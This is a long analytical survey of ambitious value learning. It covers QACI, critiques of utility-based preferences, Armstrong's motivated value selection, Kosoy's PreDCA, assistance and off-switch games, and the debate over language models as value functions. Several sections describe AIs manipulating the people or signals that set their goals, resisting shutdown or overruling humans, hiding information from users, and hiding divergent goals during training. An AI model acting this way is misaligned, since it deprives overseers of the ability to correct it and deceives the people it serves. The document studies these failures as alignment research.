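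Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) divides the reflection into short periods. A researcher receives a question in one computer file and later saves an answer in another. The AI's goal refers to the answer the researcher would have saved if the first file had contained a different question. An answer can include the next question, so a long chain of short periods can replace one enormous period of thought. This keeps each period close to ordinary life, which reduces the risk that a simulated person loses their mind. However, the goal has to identify the two files in a mathematical description of the world, and an error in one answer can carry over into all the later ones.

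### Whether preferences are the right thing to look for

Kosoy assumes that a rational person's preferences fit a utility function. Armstrong thinks people don't have a utility function but constructs one for them anyway, mainly because utility functions are more stable than other goals when an AI modifies itself. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues, rejects both Kosoy's assumption and the aim of constructing a utility function. It argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a ranking of options alone leaves out what an AI would need to know to extend the ranking to new cases. For example, someone may prefer one film to another because it is funnier or because it is more honest, and the two reasons lead to different recommendations.

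The paper also argues that people lack some preferences altogether. Its example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option without regarding them as equally good. A utility function can't represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

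Slightly improving one option can distinguish such a gap from a tie. Suppose someone forced to choose between the two countries picks each half the time, and still does so when the secure country also offers a slightly higher income. Offered the secure country with or without the extra income, the same person takes the extra income 98% of the time. Under the exponential choice rule with β = 1, the first two results imply that the extra income adds no utility, while the third implies that it adds ln 49, or about 3.9, so no set of utilities fits all three.

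*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers usually collect preference data by making people pick one of two answers, without letting them say that they can't compare the two, so a fully rational person may look irrational. A program that treated these data as accurate would mistake the person's incomplete preferences for an error.

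Kosoy could reply that the gap is itself a kind of error. A traditional argument for this view is that a trader could exploit anyone with incomplete preferences. Suppose you own A, and B is incomparable both with A and with A minus £1. You might swap A for B, then B for A minus £1, and end up £1 worse off. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites work by the philosopher Elliott Thornley showing that you can prevent this by never accepting an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Having given up A, you would refuse A minus £1. Someone who follows this rule has no complete utility function but can't be exploited in this way, so not every departure from utility maximisation is a bias.

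This weakens Kosoy's case without showing that values are too vague to learn. The 2025 paper keeps utilities but allows a person to have several at once. One option is then better than another only if it is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. If the committee's two members stand for two values held by one person, the rule ranks C above D but doesn't rank A, B and C against one another. A program could learn that much with some confidence. But a very capable AI acting without correction would still have to choose between incomparable options, and the rule wouldn't determine which one it should choose.

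Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an AI can safely learn a reward function for a narrow task, such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against cost. But they argue that a general assistant should follow standards for what makes a good assistant, which the people affected would agree on. When a person faces a hard choice, a good assistant helps them understand it and stays neutral about the answer. This proposal is attractive, but it leaves the decision to the person, whereas ambitious value learning is meant for an AI that no longer needs anyone to decide.

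The standards are also needed to rule out some preferences, which a record of preferences cannot do. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad point out that some people are sociopaths or sadists, and doubt that AI should follow human preferences. Armstrong accepts that his own method would remove preferences that depend on factual errors but would still produce an evil utility function for an evil person. He leaves removing the wish to harm others to a later stage, when someone combines many people's utility functions.

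Later work has mostly extended the criticism. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes "thick models of value", which are richer than a ranking of options. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that current methods for tuning language models treat preferences as uniform and unchanging, even when developers try to include a range of views. A defender of preferences could answer that a sufficiently detailed utility function can include a person's reasons, their history and how they expect to change. This answer works for changes that come from learning. If Clara stops liking cake because she learns that it harms her arteries, the program can aim for what she would want if she were informed. It has no such target if she takes up a new way of life and comes to value different things, because she is no better informed after the change than before it, and no worse.

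The problem gets worse when the AI causes the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with a system, so the system helps produce the evidence it learns from. If the only test is whether people get what they say they want, an AI that respects their choices and an AI that has trained them to want what is easy to provide could both pass. Christiano's definition offers some protection because it fixes the setting for the person's reflection before the AI acts. A program that keeps inferring values from everyday behaviour lacks this protection unless it includes a rule about which influences on a person are legitimate.

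## Finding the right human and keeping the evidence intact

Even a perfect rule for inferring values is useless until the program can identify the person whose values it should infer. It has to find Clara in the physical world and work out which events are her choices. Its inferences also have to stay reliable once the AI starts to act, because a capable AI could change Clara's behaviour, or the records of it, before learning what she wants.

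### A signal that the AI can set

Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a very short program. It contains two goals, and a signal that people will send in the future determines which one counts. If the AI expects to achieve 10 units of the first goal or 3 of the second, it does best by making sure that the signal selects the first, whatever people meant to send. The programmers intended the signal as evidence of what they want, but in the program it is only an event that affects the score.

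An alarm button has similar weaknesses. It doesn't help if people notice a problem too late, and an AI could destroy the button or alter the person who would press it.

An AI that learns its values by asking questions has subtler options. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, suggests that it could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or use leading questions. It could also choose between versions of the trolley problem. People tend to react differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person than to pushing one person in front of it, although the two cases are formally quite similar. If the AI is supposed to generalise from simple examples, it could ask about whichever case points towards the values it prefers.

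Armstrong's main example shows why an AI might want to do this. An AI thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers beforehand which is right. Judged by its present mixture of values, one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. If it asks, it expects each answer half the time, so asking is worth

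0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1

Without asking, it can cause three deaths and get 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

One repair is to make the AI judge each possible future by the values it would have learned in that future. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the AI asks. But if the AI can already predict that the programmers will say "cake", it will avoid asking, because asking would commit it to a single cake, worth 1, while staying ignorant would leave its values evenly split and make three deaths worth 1.5. If cakes had been the easier option, the AI would have schemed to get someone to say "cake".

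To prevent this, Armstrong borrows a principle from probability theory. Someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them of something should already be convinced today. Likewise, no action the AI takes should change the average of its future probabilities that a given set of values is right. Under this rule, an AI that is certain it will hear "cake" would already have to value cake.

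The condition also has to hold given any particular fact. Suppose the AI doesn't know whether cake or death is the right thing to make. It can make three of the easier one or one of the harder one, but will find out which is easier only just before it acts. If it makes three of the easier one, which has an even chance of being right, it expects to score 1.5. If someone reliable is about to tell it that the harder one is right, it can expect only 1, so it would rather not listen. The condition holds overall, because the news leaves cake and death equally likely, but it fails given the fact of which one is easier.

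Armstrong's condition can be written in one line, but he doesn't know how to build a general agent that satisfies it, and he suspects it may be too strong to be useful. It does rule out some simple programs. For example, a program that defined Clara's values as whatever she most recently said would violate the condition as soon as the AI could influence what she says.

He also describes an AI that is indifferent to changes in its values. When its utility function changes from u to v, the program adds a constant to compensate:

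new utility = v − (expected v after the change) + (expected u without the change)

If the AI expects 10 from u and 4 from v, it receives v − 4 + 10 after the change, which has an expected value of 10, so it gains nothing by blocking or hastening the change. But it has no reason to preserve the mechanism that updates its values, and it might build other machines that lack one. It would also give up anything it will value later for a tiny gain now. The formula doesn't ensure that v is a good utility function either.

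### Which part of the world is Clara

The goal would be harder to tamper with if it referred to Clara herself instead of a signal from her. But then the program has to identify which part of the AI's world model is Clara. This problem is called ontology identification, and Yudkowsky raised the same difficulty about strawberries. Clara is harder to specify than a strawberry because the program also has to identify her choices.

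Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, asks where the boundary of a person lies. A person's outputs could be their muscle contractions or the electrical activity at the edge of their brain, and it isn't obvious whether their inner monologue should count. If only Clara's muscle contractions count, the program's data would include her reaching for the cake but not her silent resolution to stop, which it would have if her inner monologue counted too.

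If programmers attach sensors to Clara's arm, the AI may learn a goal that refers to the sensors instead of the arm. Both goals fit all the training data, but an AI with the sensor goal could satisfy it by feeding signals into the sensors.

Another approach would be to state the goal in familiar terms, such as people and meals, and require every physical hypothesis to include a translation into them. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* objects that the translation makes strange hypotheses simple to state, such as a law that doubles a basic constant of physics if all the paperclips are red. This law would be extremely complicated if stated in terms of particles, but it takes only a few more bits once a hypothesis contains a definition of "paperclip". An AI that prefers simple hypotheses would then have to take it fairly seriously.

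Kosoy and Appel therefore attach value to computations. A program stays the same whether the AI describes the hardware as molecules or quantum fields. Clara is then roughly the program that her brain runs, and her choices are its outputs. An agent that wanted diamonds would care about simulations of the physics that defines a diamond. Attaching value to computations lets the AI describe values in the same way under every physical theory, but it assumes that everything people care about is a computation. Someone who wants an old oak wood to survive may not agree that they want the universe to keep running a certain program.

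### A world with no one at the centre

The standard theoretical model of an ideal agent, AIXI, uses hypotheses that predict the agent's observations from its actions. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* calls such agents Cartesian because they divide the universe into themselves and everything else. The laws of physics don't specify where the AI's camera is, so each hypothesis needs extra rules that locate the camera and translate particles into pixels.

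This gives too much importance to events that look simple through the camera. If someone throws a towel over the lens, every pixel goes black, which is very simple to describe in terms of pixels. A hypothesis in which physics changes when that happens is therefore only slightly more complex than one in which physics stays the same, so the AI would be seriously unsure whether covering the lens changes the laws of physics.

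A Cartesian agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't favour a theory for explaining how the agent came to exist. This considerably handicaps a program that has to find out who built it.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism instead describes the universe from the outside, with the AI as one of the things in it. The AI can't hold a complete model of something larger than itself, so the theory uses infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy introduces this in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022) as a way to analyse learning when the true environment may not be among the learner's hypotheses. Roughly, an infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and plans for the worst of them.

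The agent has beliefs about the physical world and about what every program would output, including programs it hasn't run. The bridge transform lets it test whether a program is running by checking whether the world would look different if the program's output were different. For example, a thermostat's program turns the heating on below 18 degrees. If its output at 15 degrees were "off", the house would be colder, so the program is running. If a program for the quadrillionth digit of π gave a different answer and nothing else changed, the agent would have no reason to think that anyone was running it.

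The test also works with probabilities. Suppose a lamp would be on 90% of the time if a program output 1, and 20% of the time if it output 0. The two distributions differ by 0.7, and Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the program is not running is then at most 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. They get no upper limit on the probability that it is running. The AI can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the world might always reveal some trace of it.

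If the AI used ordinary probability theory and assigned a single probability distribution to everything, the test would classify nearly every program as always running. So the AI has to be uncertain about a program's output in a way that no single probability captures.

### From the world to a user

PreDCA, which Kosoy later renamed Physicalist Superimitation, uses this test to point the AI at a person. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would:

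1. find the agents, which are running programs with a high value of g for some simple goal
2. pick out the precursors, which are agents that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently
3. filter the precursors until only the user is left
4. infer the user's utility function

It would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility over all the hypotheses, using the utility function of each hypothesis's own user.

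The third step has to narrow down an AI's enormous number of precursors. If Clara switches the AI on, she is a precursor, but so are the engineers who designed its chips and those engineers' grandparents. One filter keeps only precursors that were causally close to the AI when it started, which favours Clara at the keyboard over a colleague in the next room. Another keeps only those with roughly human intelligence.

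*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes an AI that starts up in a room with its user. The user can see everything the AI writes on a terminal, and the AI can watch the user through a camera, so early in the AI's history the two affect each other more quickly and directly than either affects anyone else. Kosoy warns that the room must not contain any other agents, or the result could be an AI version of *The Fly*, in which an insect gets into a scientist's machine along with him. The AI discards any hypothesis that contains no user or more than one.

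The protocol also fixes the user at a moment in time. Suppose Clara starts the AI at noon. The AI's goal depends on the program her brain was running just before noon, which nothing later can change. The AI could spend the afternoon persuading her to love cake, but this wouldn't make cake any more valuable by the AI's goal. Forging her diary wouldn't help either, because the goal refers to the real Clara and a forgery would only mislead the AI. This removes the incentive that spoiled Yudkowsky's two-goal program.

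Because the user is a program and not just a record of behaviour, the AI can consider what Clara would have done in situations she never faced. That answers one of the questions about boundaries. But many programs would have produced the same past behaviour, so the AI needs another rule to choose between them. Kosoy suggests preferring programs with shorter descriptions.

Fixing the user at one moment has its own drawbacks. If Clara changes her mind at three o'clock, the AI has to take this into account only as far as she would have wanted at noon. Most people want to be able to change their minds, so a good inference would include that wish. Soto (2022), in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, accepts that the user would probably want to leave many decisions to future generations. He still worries that the method would permanently affect the future, because a person's behaviour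 contains so many systematic biases that even a very good theory might preserve some as values.

PreDCA also starts with a single user, and Kosoy leaves its extension to groups as an exercise for the reader. The extension may turn out to be a technical detail, but it matters politically because it determines whose AI it is.

### Objections to PreDCA

In an online discussion of the protocol, a reader pointed out that an AI has to reconstruct Clara's past choices from photographs, receipts and the contents of her house, and that someone could destroy this evidence or plant false evidence. The reply was that the physical world is so interconnected that destroying or forging evidence leaves traces, which a capable enough AI could find. The reader wondered whether there would be enough traces, and whether anyone could put a bound on them, since blowing up many things at once might destroy more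 than the AI could recover.

The defence then was that an AI too weak to reconstruct the past would also be too weak to be very dangerous. This seems doubtful, because working out what someone's brain was doing at noon last Tuesday may be much harder than breaking into a power station. An AI could well manage the break-in without being able to reconstruct the brain activity. It might still behave cautiously if it accurately estimated its uncertainty about Clara, but that depends on the rest of its design.

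#### False worlds

Another objection is that a superintelligence in some hypothetical universe could try to influence ours by simulating our AI's surroundings. It could arrange the simulations so that a very simple rule locates the AI inside them. An AI that prefers simple hypotheses might then become convinced that it lives in one. The superintelligence could make the simulation differ from our world at a moment of its choosing, so that the AI took some irreversible step in the superintelligence's favour. With PreDCA, the simulation hypothesis could also change who counts as the AI's user.

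The attack doesn't require us to be in a simulation, or anyone to run one, as long as the simulation hypothesis is simple enough for the AI to assign it a high probability. This answers one reader's objection that worrying about the attack is pointless because no safety plan could survive an opponent who controls reality.

Kosoy answers that the attack depends on the Cartesian point of view. If Alice is much more influential than Bob, potential simulators have more reason to simulate her experiences, so a Cartesian Alice will take the idea of being in a simulation more seriously than a Cartesian Bob will. This difference should disappear for physicalist agents, because anyone who simulates Alice in detail also has to simulate Bob, whom she often sees, and Bob will know this. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs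 if they start with similar ones and share most of their evidence. If Clara and the AI were such a pair, the AI wouldn't come to believe anything about simulations that she would reject.

The conjecture is informal, and it applies to Clara only if she is a physicalist agent, which Kosoy considers unclear. The simulators might also succeed with a crude copy of Clara that she wouldn't recognise as herself. The filter for human intelligence is meant to help by excluding superintelligent impostors. Soto doubts that even adding a model of human psychology would help much, because among so many possible attackers some would resemble humans as closely as the model required.

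#### Imperfect searches

Once an AI using PreDCA has settled on a hypothesis about the world, that hypothesis fixes its goal. PreDCA's defenders concluded that only a false hypothesis could corrupt the AI's behaviour. A commenter replied that this would be true only of a perfect search. A real AI would have to use shortcuts to look for hypotheses and plans, and a long search with shortcuts can select for processes that are good at surviving the search, whatever else they do. Such a process might pursue an aim of its own. The person who wrote the summary under discussion agreed, and said that PreDCA might have moved a hard part of the problem elsewhere without solving it.

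Soto has the same main worry. To find the truth about the world, the AI has to search an enormous space of hypotheses. Its hypotheses determine its actions, so this space may be about as large and dangerous as the space of possible AIs, and someone still has to keep the bad hypotheses out.

Another commenter complained that PreDCA appeared to solve this problem by assuming that somebody would later invent an ideal theory of learning with provable guarantees. The reply conceded that this central piece was missing, and said that Kosoy might have good reasons to expect it to be achievable, but that others should be suspicious of optimism until they had seen those reasons. That is fair, and it affects how short the program really is, because the four steps fit in a few lines only by leaving most of the problem to a theory that nobody has finished.

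#### Programs that nobody runs

Soto also found a more specific flaw in the test for running programs. The test picks out any program whose output the universe contains information about, even if nobody is running it. Suppose one program tries to prove that a system of axioms is consistent, another tries to derive a contradiction from it, and only the first is running. If one succeeds, the other can't. An AI that understands this connection will conclude that the world would also look different if the second program's output were different, so the second program passes the test too.

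By the same reasoning, a program that always makes the opposite choice to Clara's would pass whenever Clara does. The later steps might reject it, for example because it pursues every simple goal badly. But Soto thinks a small patch won't remove the flaw, because it follows too naturally from the framework. He also points out that the theory doesn't define how many copies of a computation are running. Most people think it matters whether one person suffers or a thousand do, even if the thousand are exactly alike, and an inferred utility function would have to express this even though the framework has no such number.

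### What researchers have worked out since

In 2023 Kosoy described the protocol as informal. She planned to complete most of the theory of agents first, then prove results about toy models of the protocol and gradually make the assumptions more realistic.

In a later comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy lists work that had appeared since. Gergely Szűcs used infra-Bayesian physicalism to interpret quantum mechanics. Her student Hanna Gabor developed infra-Bayesian haggling, which Kosoy considered the most promising approach to situations with several agents. Another student, Ali Cataltepe, found a way to account for the running time of programs. Kosoy also thought that a proposed solution to the monotonicity problem, the subject of the non-monotonic theory of 2025, could be very important.

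Work has continued, mostly on foundations. Recent papers listed on Kosoy's profile include one on learners that may give several answers when they are unsure, and one, led by Appel, on how quickly an agent can learn to make good decisions when its models leave some probabilities open. *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* links to posts about a lecture series on statistical learning theory for alignment researchers, released in October 2025, and about Kosoy's search for people to mentor in January 2026. These are steps towards the missing theory of learning, but they don't specify how to recognise a user, and nobody has yet turned the whole protocol into a formal model.

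### Keeping the question open

PreDCA takes its evidence from the past so that the AI can't tamper with it. In assistance games, the AI instead keeps learning from the person as it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced these games in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a range of possible reward functions and treats whatever the human does as evidence.

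The robot has no reason to forge this evidence, since the true reward function is a fact about the human that a forgery wouldn't change. The human also has a reason to teach. The paper shows that a person who chooses informative actions may help the robot more than one who behaves as well as possible on their own. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers a similar arrangement, except that its AI would know the person's whole policy in advance and so would have much less to learn from watching.

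*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), a later paper by the same group, shows why uncertainty should make a robot accept correction. Suppose a robot has a plan that is worth +10 to Clara if it is good and −10 if it is bad. The robot can act at once, or let Clara decide and get 0 if she stops the plan.

| AI's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Let Clara decide, if she is never wrong | Let Clara decide, if she is wrong 10% of the time |
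|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

If Clara is never wrong, the AI always does at least as well by letting her decide. If she is sometimes wrong, it does better to defer only when its confidence is below her reliability. An AI that is 99% sure will overrule Clara if she is right 90% of the time, and she should want it to if its confidence is justified.

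A wrong model of Clara can make the AI very sure of something false. Suppose it assumes that she has an 80% chance of picking the food that is better for her at each meal, and it starts with no opinion on whether that is cake or salad. Each cake she picks then multiplies the odds in favour of cake by 4, and each salad divides them by 4. Once she has picked cake two more times than salad, the AI is 94% sure that cake is better and stops deferring to her. After 15 cakes and 5 salads, the odds are 4^10, or about a million to one. If Clara then asks the AI to stop bringing cake and it gives her request the same weight as a meal, the odds only fall to about 260,000 to one, so it keeps bringing cake.

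Yudkowsky calls a more general version of this the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that defers only because it has something to learn will stop deferring when it expects to learn nothing more, even if it has learned the wrong thing. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) constructs cases in which a programmer's error in specifying the range of possible reward functions removes the AI's incentive to obey a shutdown command just when people would most want to switch it off.

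Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of assistance games, replies that designers should give the AI a very wide range of possible preferences, so that it can't rule out the true ones. If it then becomes certain for good reasons, it has learned what people want and no longer needs correcting. This is a good reply to errors that further evidence would expose, but it doesn't help with interpretations of Clara's values that fit all her behaviour equally well, because her behaviour can't change the relative probabilities the designers gave them.

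Another reply is to have the AI watch for signs that its model is wrong. In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), Milli and colleagues studied how a robot could begin to detect such errors, and concluded that robots should err on the side of obedience. Carey wanted a shutdown command that would work as long as one small, carefully checked part of the program was correct, even if the AI's beliefs about human values were badly wrong. That looks safer than relying on value learning, but it means giving up the hope that a correct inference rule would produce obedience by itself.

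Until recently, researchers could solve assistance games only for small examples. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. The assistant was not told which house a person wanted, and there were more than 10^400 possible goals. Participants needed significantly fewer actions to finish their buildings with its help. This is impressive progress on a narrow task, where a wrong guess misplaces a few blocks that the person can then remove.

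Theoretical results have been less comforting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025) considers an AI and a human who each know things the other doesn't. Even if the human is perfectly rational, the pair sometimes does best when the AI avoids being switched off. For instance, if Clara would stop any unfamiliar plan, and the AI has evidence she lacks that its unfamiliar plan is good, waiting for her permission would mean losing a good plan. The paper also proves that letting the two share limited information can make the AI defer less.

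*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons et al., 2024) proves that an assistance game can even give the AI a reason to interfere with what the human sees. For example, if a person responds only to immediate outcomes, the AI may hide information to find out what they prefer. The test for confirmation bias that Biechy and colleagues proposed is similar, since it secretly makes a person's favourite option fail. An AI in an assistance game has a motive to run such tests on Clara, because what it learns will help it serve her. If she objects to being deceived, that should count against the tests, but the AI may have to run some before it finds out that she objects.

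## Learning the inference rule instead of writing it

Kosoy's score, Armstrong's synthesis and most models of human error are rules that people write by hand. The alternative is to write a short training procedure that learns the rule from data.

### The lesson from image recognition

*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* argues for learning the inference rule by comparing Armstrong's plan to early image recognition. For a long time, researchers tried to recognise images using hand-designed features and steps of reasoning that a person could follow. They eventually succeeded with much larger models, far more computing power and almost no hand-designed features. The bitter lesson is AI researchers' name for this pattern, in which general methods keep overtaking systems built on experts' knowledge. The essay describes Armstrong's outline as better than most proposals, but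 as mainly a list of human-designed parts, some of which a big model might handle better.

If this is right, the program people have to write could be very short. A bare-bones script for training a small language model takes a few hundred lines, not counting the training data or the billions of numbers that training produces. A person can read and check the whole script but won't know what rule it will produce.

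The essay argues that a model trained only to predict people is unlikely to solve the problem. Human values appear only at a certain level of description, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. With enough resources, a model scored on prediction will move towards lower-level descriptions. It might predict Clara's meals by tracking her neurons, without containing anything that corresponds to her idea of health.

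A commenter on the essay replied that people's brains also encode the world differently, yet a visitor to a foreign country can learn the local values fairly well. The essayist answered that the level of description matters in new situations. Someone who wants to be healthy might happily become a cyborg, while someone who wants their organs to stay as they are would refuse. Present-day medicine would treat both people in much the same way, so an observer may not be able to tell them apart by their current choices.

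The commenter thought this was just the ordinary problem of generalisation, which machine learning has to solve anyway. The essayist replied that "generalising well" can mean at least three things:

- predicting people's answers to more moral questions of the same kind as those in the training data
- predicting their answers to new kinds of question, much as a program that has learned to write the numbers 0 to 20 in binary might have to write 33
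- giving better answers than the people who supplied the data, as some programs do when they learn an Atari game from human players and then outplay them

Ambitious value learning requires better answers than people give, and getting better at predicting familiar answers may not help achieve it. The essayist notes that in the Atari examples, programmers usually write the model of the human player by hand.

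The commenter suggested finding every reasonable generalisation, constructing cases on which they disagree, and asking people about those cases. If each answer rules out half the candidates, 20 questions will reduce about a million candidates to one. But if people get each answer wrong 5% of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Asking again would correct random mistakes, but not the errors that worried the essayist. People sometimes say foolish things about remote situations to protect their self-image, and they may do so every time they are asked.

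### GPT-4 as a value function

By 2023, language models were answering ethical questions well enough to revive the argument about short programs. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI's researchers should now expect alignment to be easier than they had thought. He was writing about value identification, the problem of finding an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. He said that OpenAI's GPT-4 usually answered ethical questions reasonably and did what people meant, even when their words were ambiguous. He expected that programmers would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good and use its answers as a value function about as good as an ordinary person's judgement.

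Barnett contrasted this with MIRI's older stories. In one by Yudkowsky, a person asks a genie to get their mother out of a building, and the genie throws her out. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI told the story of Mickey Mouse telling a magic broom to fill a cauldron and ending up with a flooded room. Barnett didn't expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at such tasks.

A commenter on Barnett's post restated the argument in terms of program length, saying that pointing a machine at roughly human values now takes only a line of code that calls GPT and asks what is good. Barnett called this a reasonably accurate summary. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, K(V), the length of the shortest program that specifies human values, may be huge, but K(V | GPT-4), the length when the program can use GPT-4, would be tiny.

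A critic replied that it would be just as short to instruct the AI to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good. The reply is fair, because we can't judge the quality of the answers from the length of the instruction. Another participant objected that a person on the phone would lack context and think more slowly than the AI, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and share its knowledge. Using a language model would avoid the practical difficulties of phoning someone, but its answers could still be wrong.

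Barnett's post relies on ordinary experience of using GPT-4, and on an offer to bet against anyone who doubted that AIs would soon judge outcomes about as reliably as humans. It doesn't measure how often GPT-4 agrees with people. This evidence shows that common sense is much easier to extract from human data than the old stories suggested, but not how the model would judge situations that nobody has faced.

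Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He thinks the complexity of values matters because it is hard to get anything into an AI's preferences, and harder to get something complicated into them. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be a real part of the machine but are not the main obstacle to building it. Barnett answered that he had never said Yudkowsky thought prediction would be hard. His claim was about having a function that people can consult, which is more than an AI's private understanding.

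Soares pointed out that the abstract of his paper on value learning says a machine could understand its designers' intentions without acting on them. But the abstract of an early version of his *The Value Learning Problem* says that formal specifications might fit human intentions poorly, which is much closer to the problem Barnett described. MIRI's researchers seem to have worried about both problems, and Barnett thought their current arguments mattered far more than their old ones.

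### Predicting approval and pursuing it

An AI can know what people would approve of without trying to bring it about, just as a skilled con artist predicts his victims' wishes very accurately without trying to fulfil them. The distinction is harder to draw for a chatbot, since predicting a helpful reply and giving one can be the same act. One participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts what people prefer and doesn't prefer it too, and nobody in the exchange had a test that would settle this.

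Another participant argued that developers can correct bad values as reliably as false beliefs by rewarding good behaviour during training. Suppose an AI learns never to lie, but its training includes a case where a lie would protect someone from the Nazis. The AI loses reward for not lying and learns the exception. As it improves, its remaining errors get smaller and the feedback becomes more precise.

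A defender of MIRI's position replied with the example of an AI that wants to calculate digits of π but has worked out that it will calculate more of them if it makes diamonds, as its programmers want. During training, it scores as well as an AI that wants diamonds. A perfect training score therefore doesn't prove that an AI has the right goal, though the example doesn't establish how often training would produce an AI that scores well while wanting something else.

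According to a further comment, the short line of code may matter less than it appears to, because improving an AI's model of the world makes everything in it easier to refer to, including goals nobody wants. The intended goal's odds depend on how complex it is compared with its rivals. Suppose that, given the AI's knowledge, "what people value" takes 60 bits to specify and "what raters will reward" takes 40. A preference for simplicity then favours the raters' approval by 2^20, or about a million to one. If a better model cuts the figures to 30 and 10 bits, both goals become easier to specify but the odds stay the same.

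### What strong optimisation does to small errors

Soares thought an AI would need concepts that remain worth pursuing however hard it pursues them. He didn't think people's answers to ethical dilemmas contain those concepts, so he thought that answering dilemmas as well as a human was the wrong test.

An example with invented numbers shows why the strength of the search matters. Suppose a model scores plans from 0 to 10 and agrees with careful human judgement on 999 plans in every 1000. The remaining plan is terrible, but the model gives it a 10. Only one plan in a million deserves a 10. An AI considers some plans at random and carries out one with the highest score.

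| Plans considered | Terrible plans scored 10, on average | Plans that deserve a 10, on average | Chance the AI picks a terrible plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 1% |
| 1000 | 1 | 0.001 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 1000 | 1 | 99.9% |

The model is 99.9% accurate in every row. A chatbot that chooses between a few replies is close to the top of the table, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about how an AI at the bottom would behave. The example assumes that the model's errors are all large overestimates. If the model were just as likely to underrate a plan, or if it overrated plans only slightly, a wide search would do less damage.

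Barnett thought that a standard much higher than human moral judgement was unreasonable and inconsistent with what MIRI's older essays had implied. The table suggests that the standard should depend on the task. A person who judged plans with 99.9% accuracy would make an excellent adviser, but it would be dangerous to let a machine search a million plans for the one this person would rate highest.

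Vojta Kovarik agrees with MIRI that predicting preferences was never the main problem. He was willing to say that current language models do care about people's preferences, but he thought the hard part was making powerful AIs care robustly, so that they would still care under much stronger pressure. He said he would change his mind if someone built a model that users couldn't trick into breaking its rules, even without extra filters on its inputs and outputs.

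Yudkowsky would rather give an AI different goals, such as having a low impact or accepting correction. He argued that these aren't in the training data, because humans don't have those values. Another participant replied that people write about these ideas, so a language model can learn them like any other concept. It probably can, but an AI that could define "low impact" perfectly might still not aim for it.

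### Preferences inferred from writing

Researchers have also used language models to infer preferences from behaviour directly. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that these models already contain strong assumptions about how people behave. Its method writes a description of what a user likes, based on how they completed a task. It then attempts the same task using the description, compares the result with what the user did, and revises the description up to three times.

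The method also breaks the description into parts, such as "use emojis", and checks each part against several examples of the user's behaviour. A language model scores each example from −2 (strongly contradicts the part) to +2 (strongly confirms it). The method deletes any part whose average score is below 0.25, if it has checked enough examples.

In one experiment, ten simulated users moved around a five-by-five grid and collected objects. Each user liked one colour and one shape, and disliked another of each. The users also picked up neutral objects that were on their way, and the text describing their moves didn't show which ones were neutral, so the method had to avoid treating every pickup as a sign of liking. The method improved by 66.2% on a program that simply copied the users.

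In the other experiment, the model summarised articles and wrote emails for users with unusual tastes in style. The method beat CIPHER, an earlier system that also inferred written descriptions of preferences, by 41.0%. Also showing the model examples of the user's writing improved performance by a further 17.9%.

The 2025 successor, PROSE, covers only writing. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, tested it with four language models of different sizes. PROSE beat CIPHER by 33%, and by 47% when the model also saw the writing samples. But adding the description to the samples improved on the samples alone by at most 9%. The description evidently adds only a little to what the model can pick up from the samples, though it still has the advantage that users can read and correct it.

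These results are useful for narrow value learning, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, simulated the human users in the writing tasks. In most of the 2024 experiments, it also inferred the preferences. A model may recognise its own style more easily than a person's.

The 2025 paper also tested whether good writing is evidence that the inferred preferences are right. On an older benchmark, the correlation between the accuracy of the preferences and the amount of editing needed was only −0.43. With better measures and a redesigned benchmark, the strongest correlation between the quality of the preferences and the quality of the writing was 0.73, which means the two share only about half of their variance (0.73² ≈ 0.53). Some of the rest is measurement noise. The researchers could measure these correlations only because they had written the users' preferences themselves.

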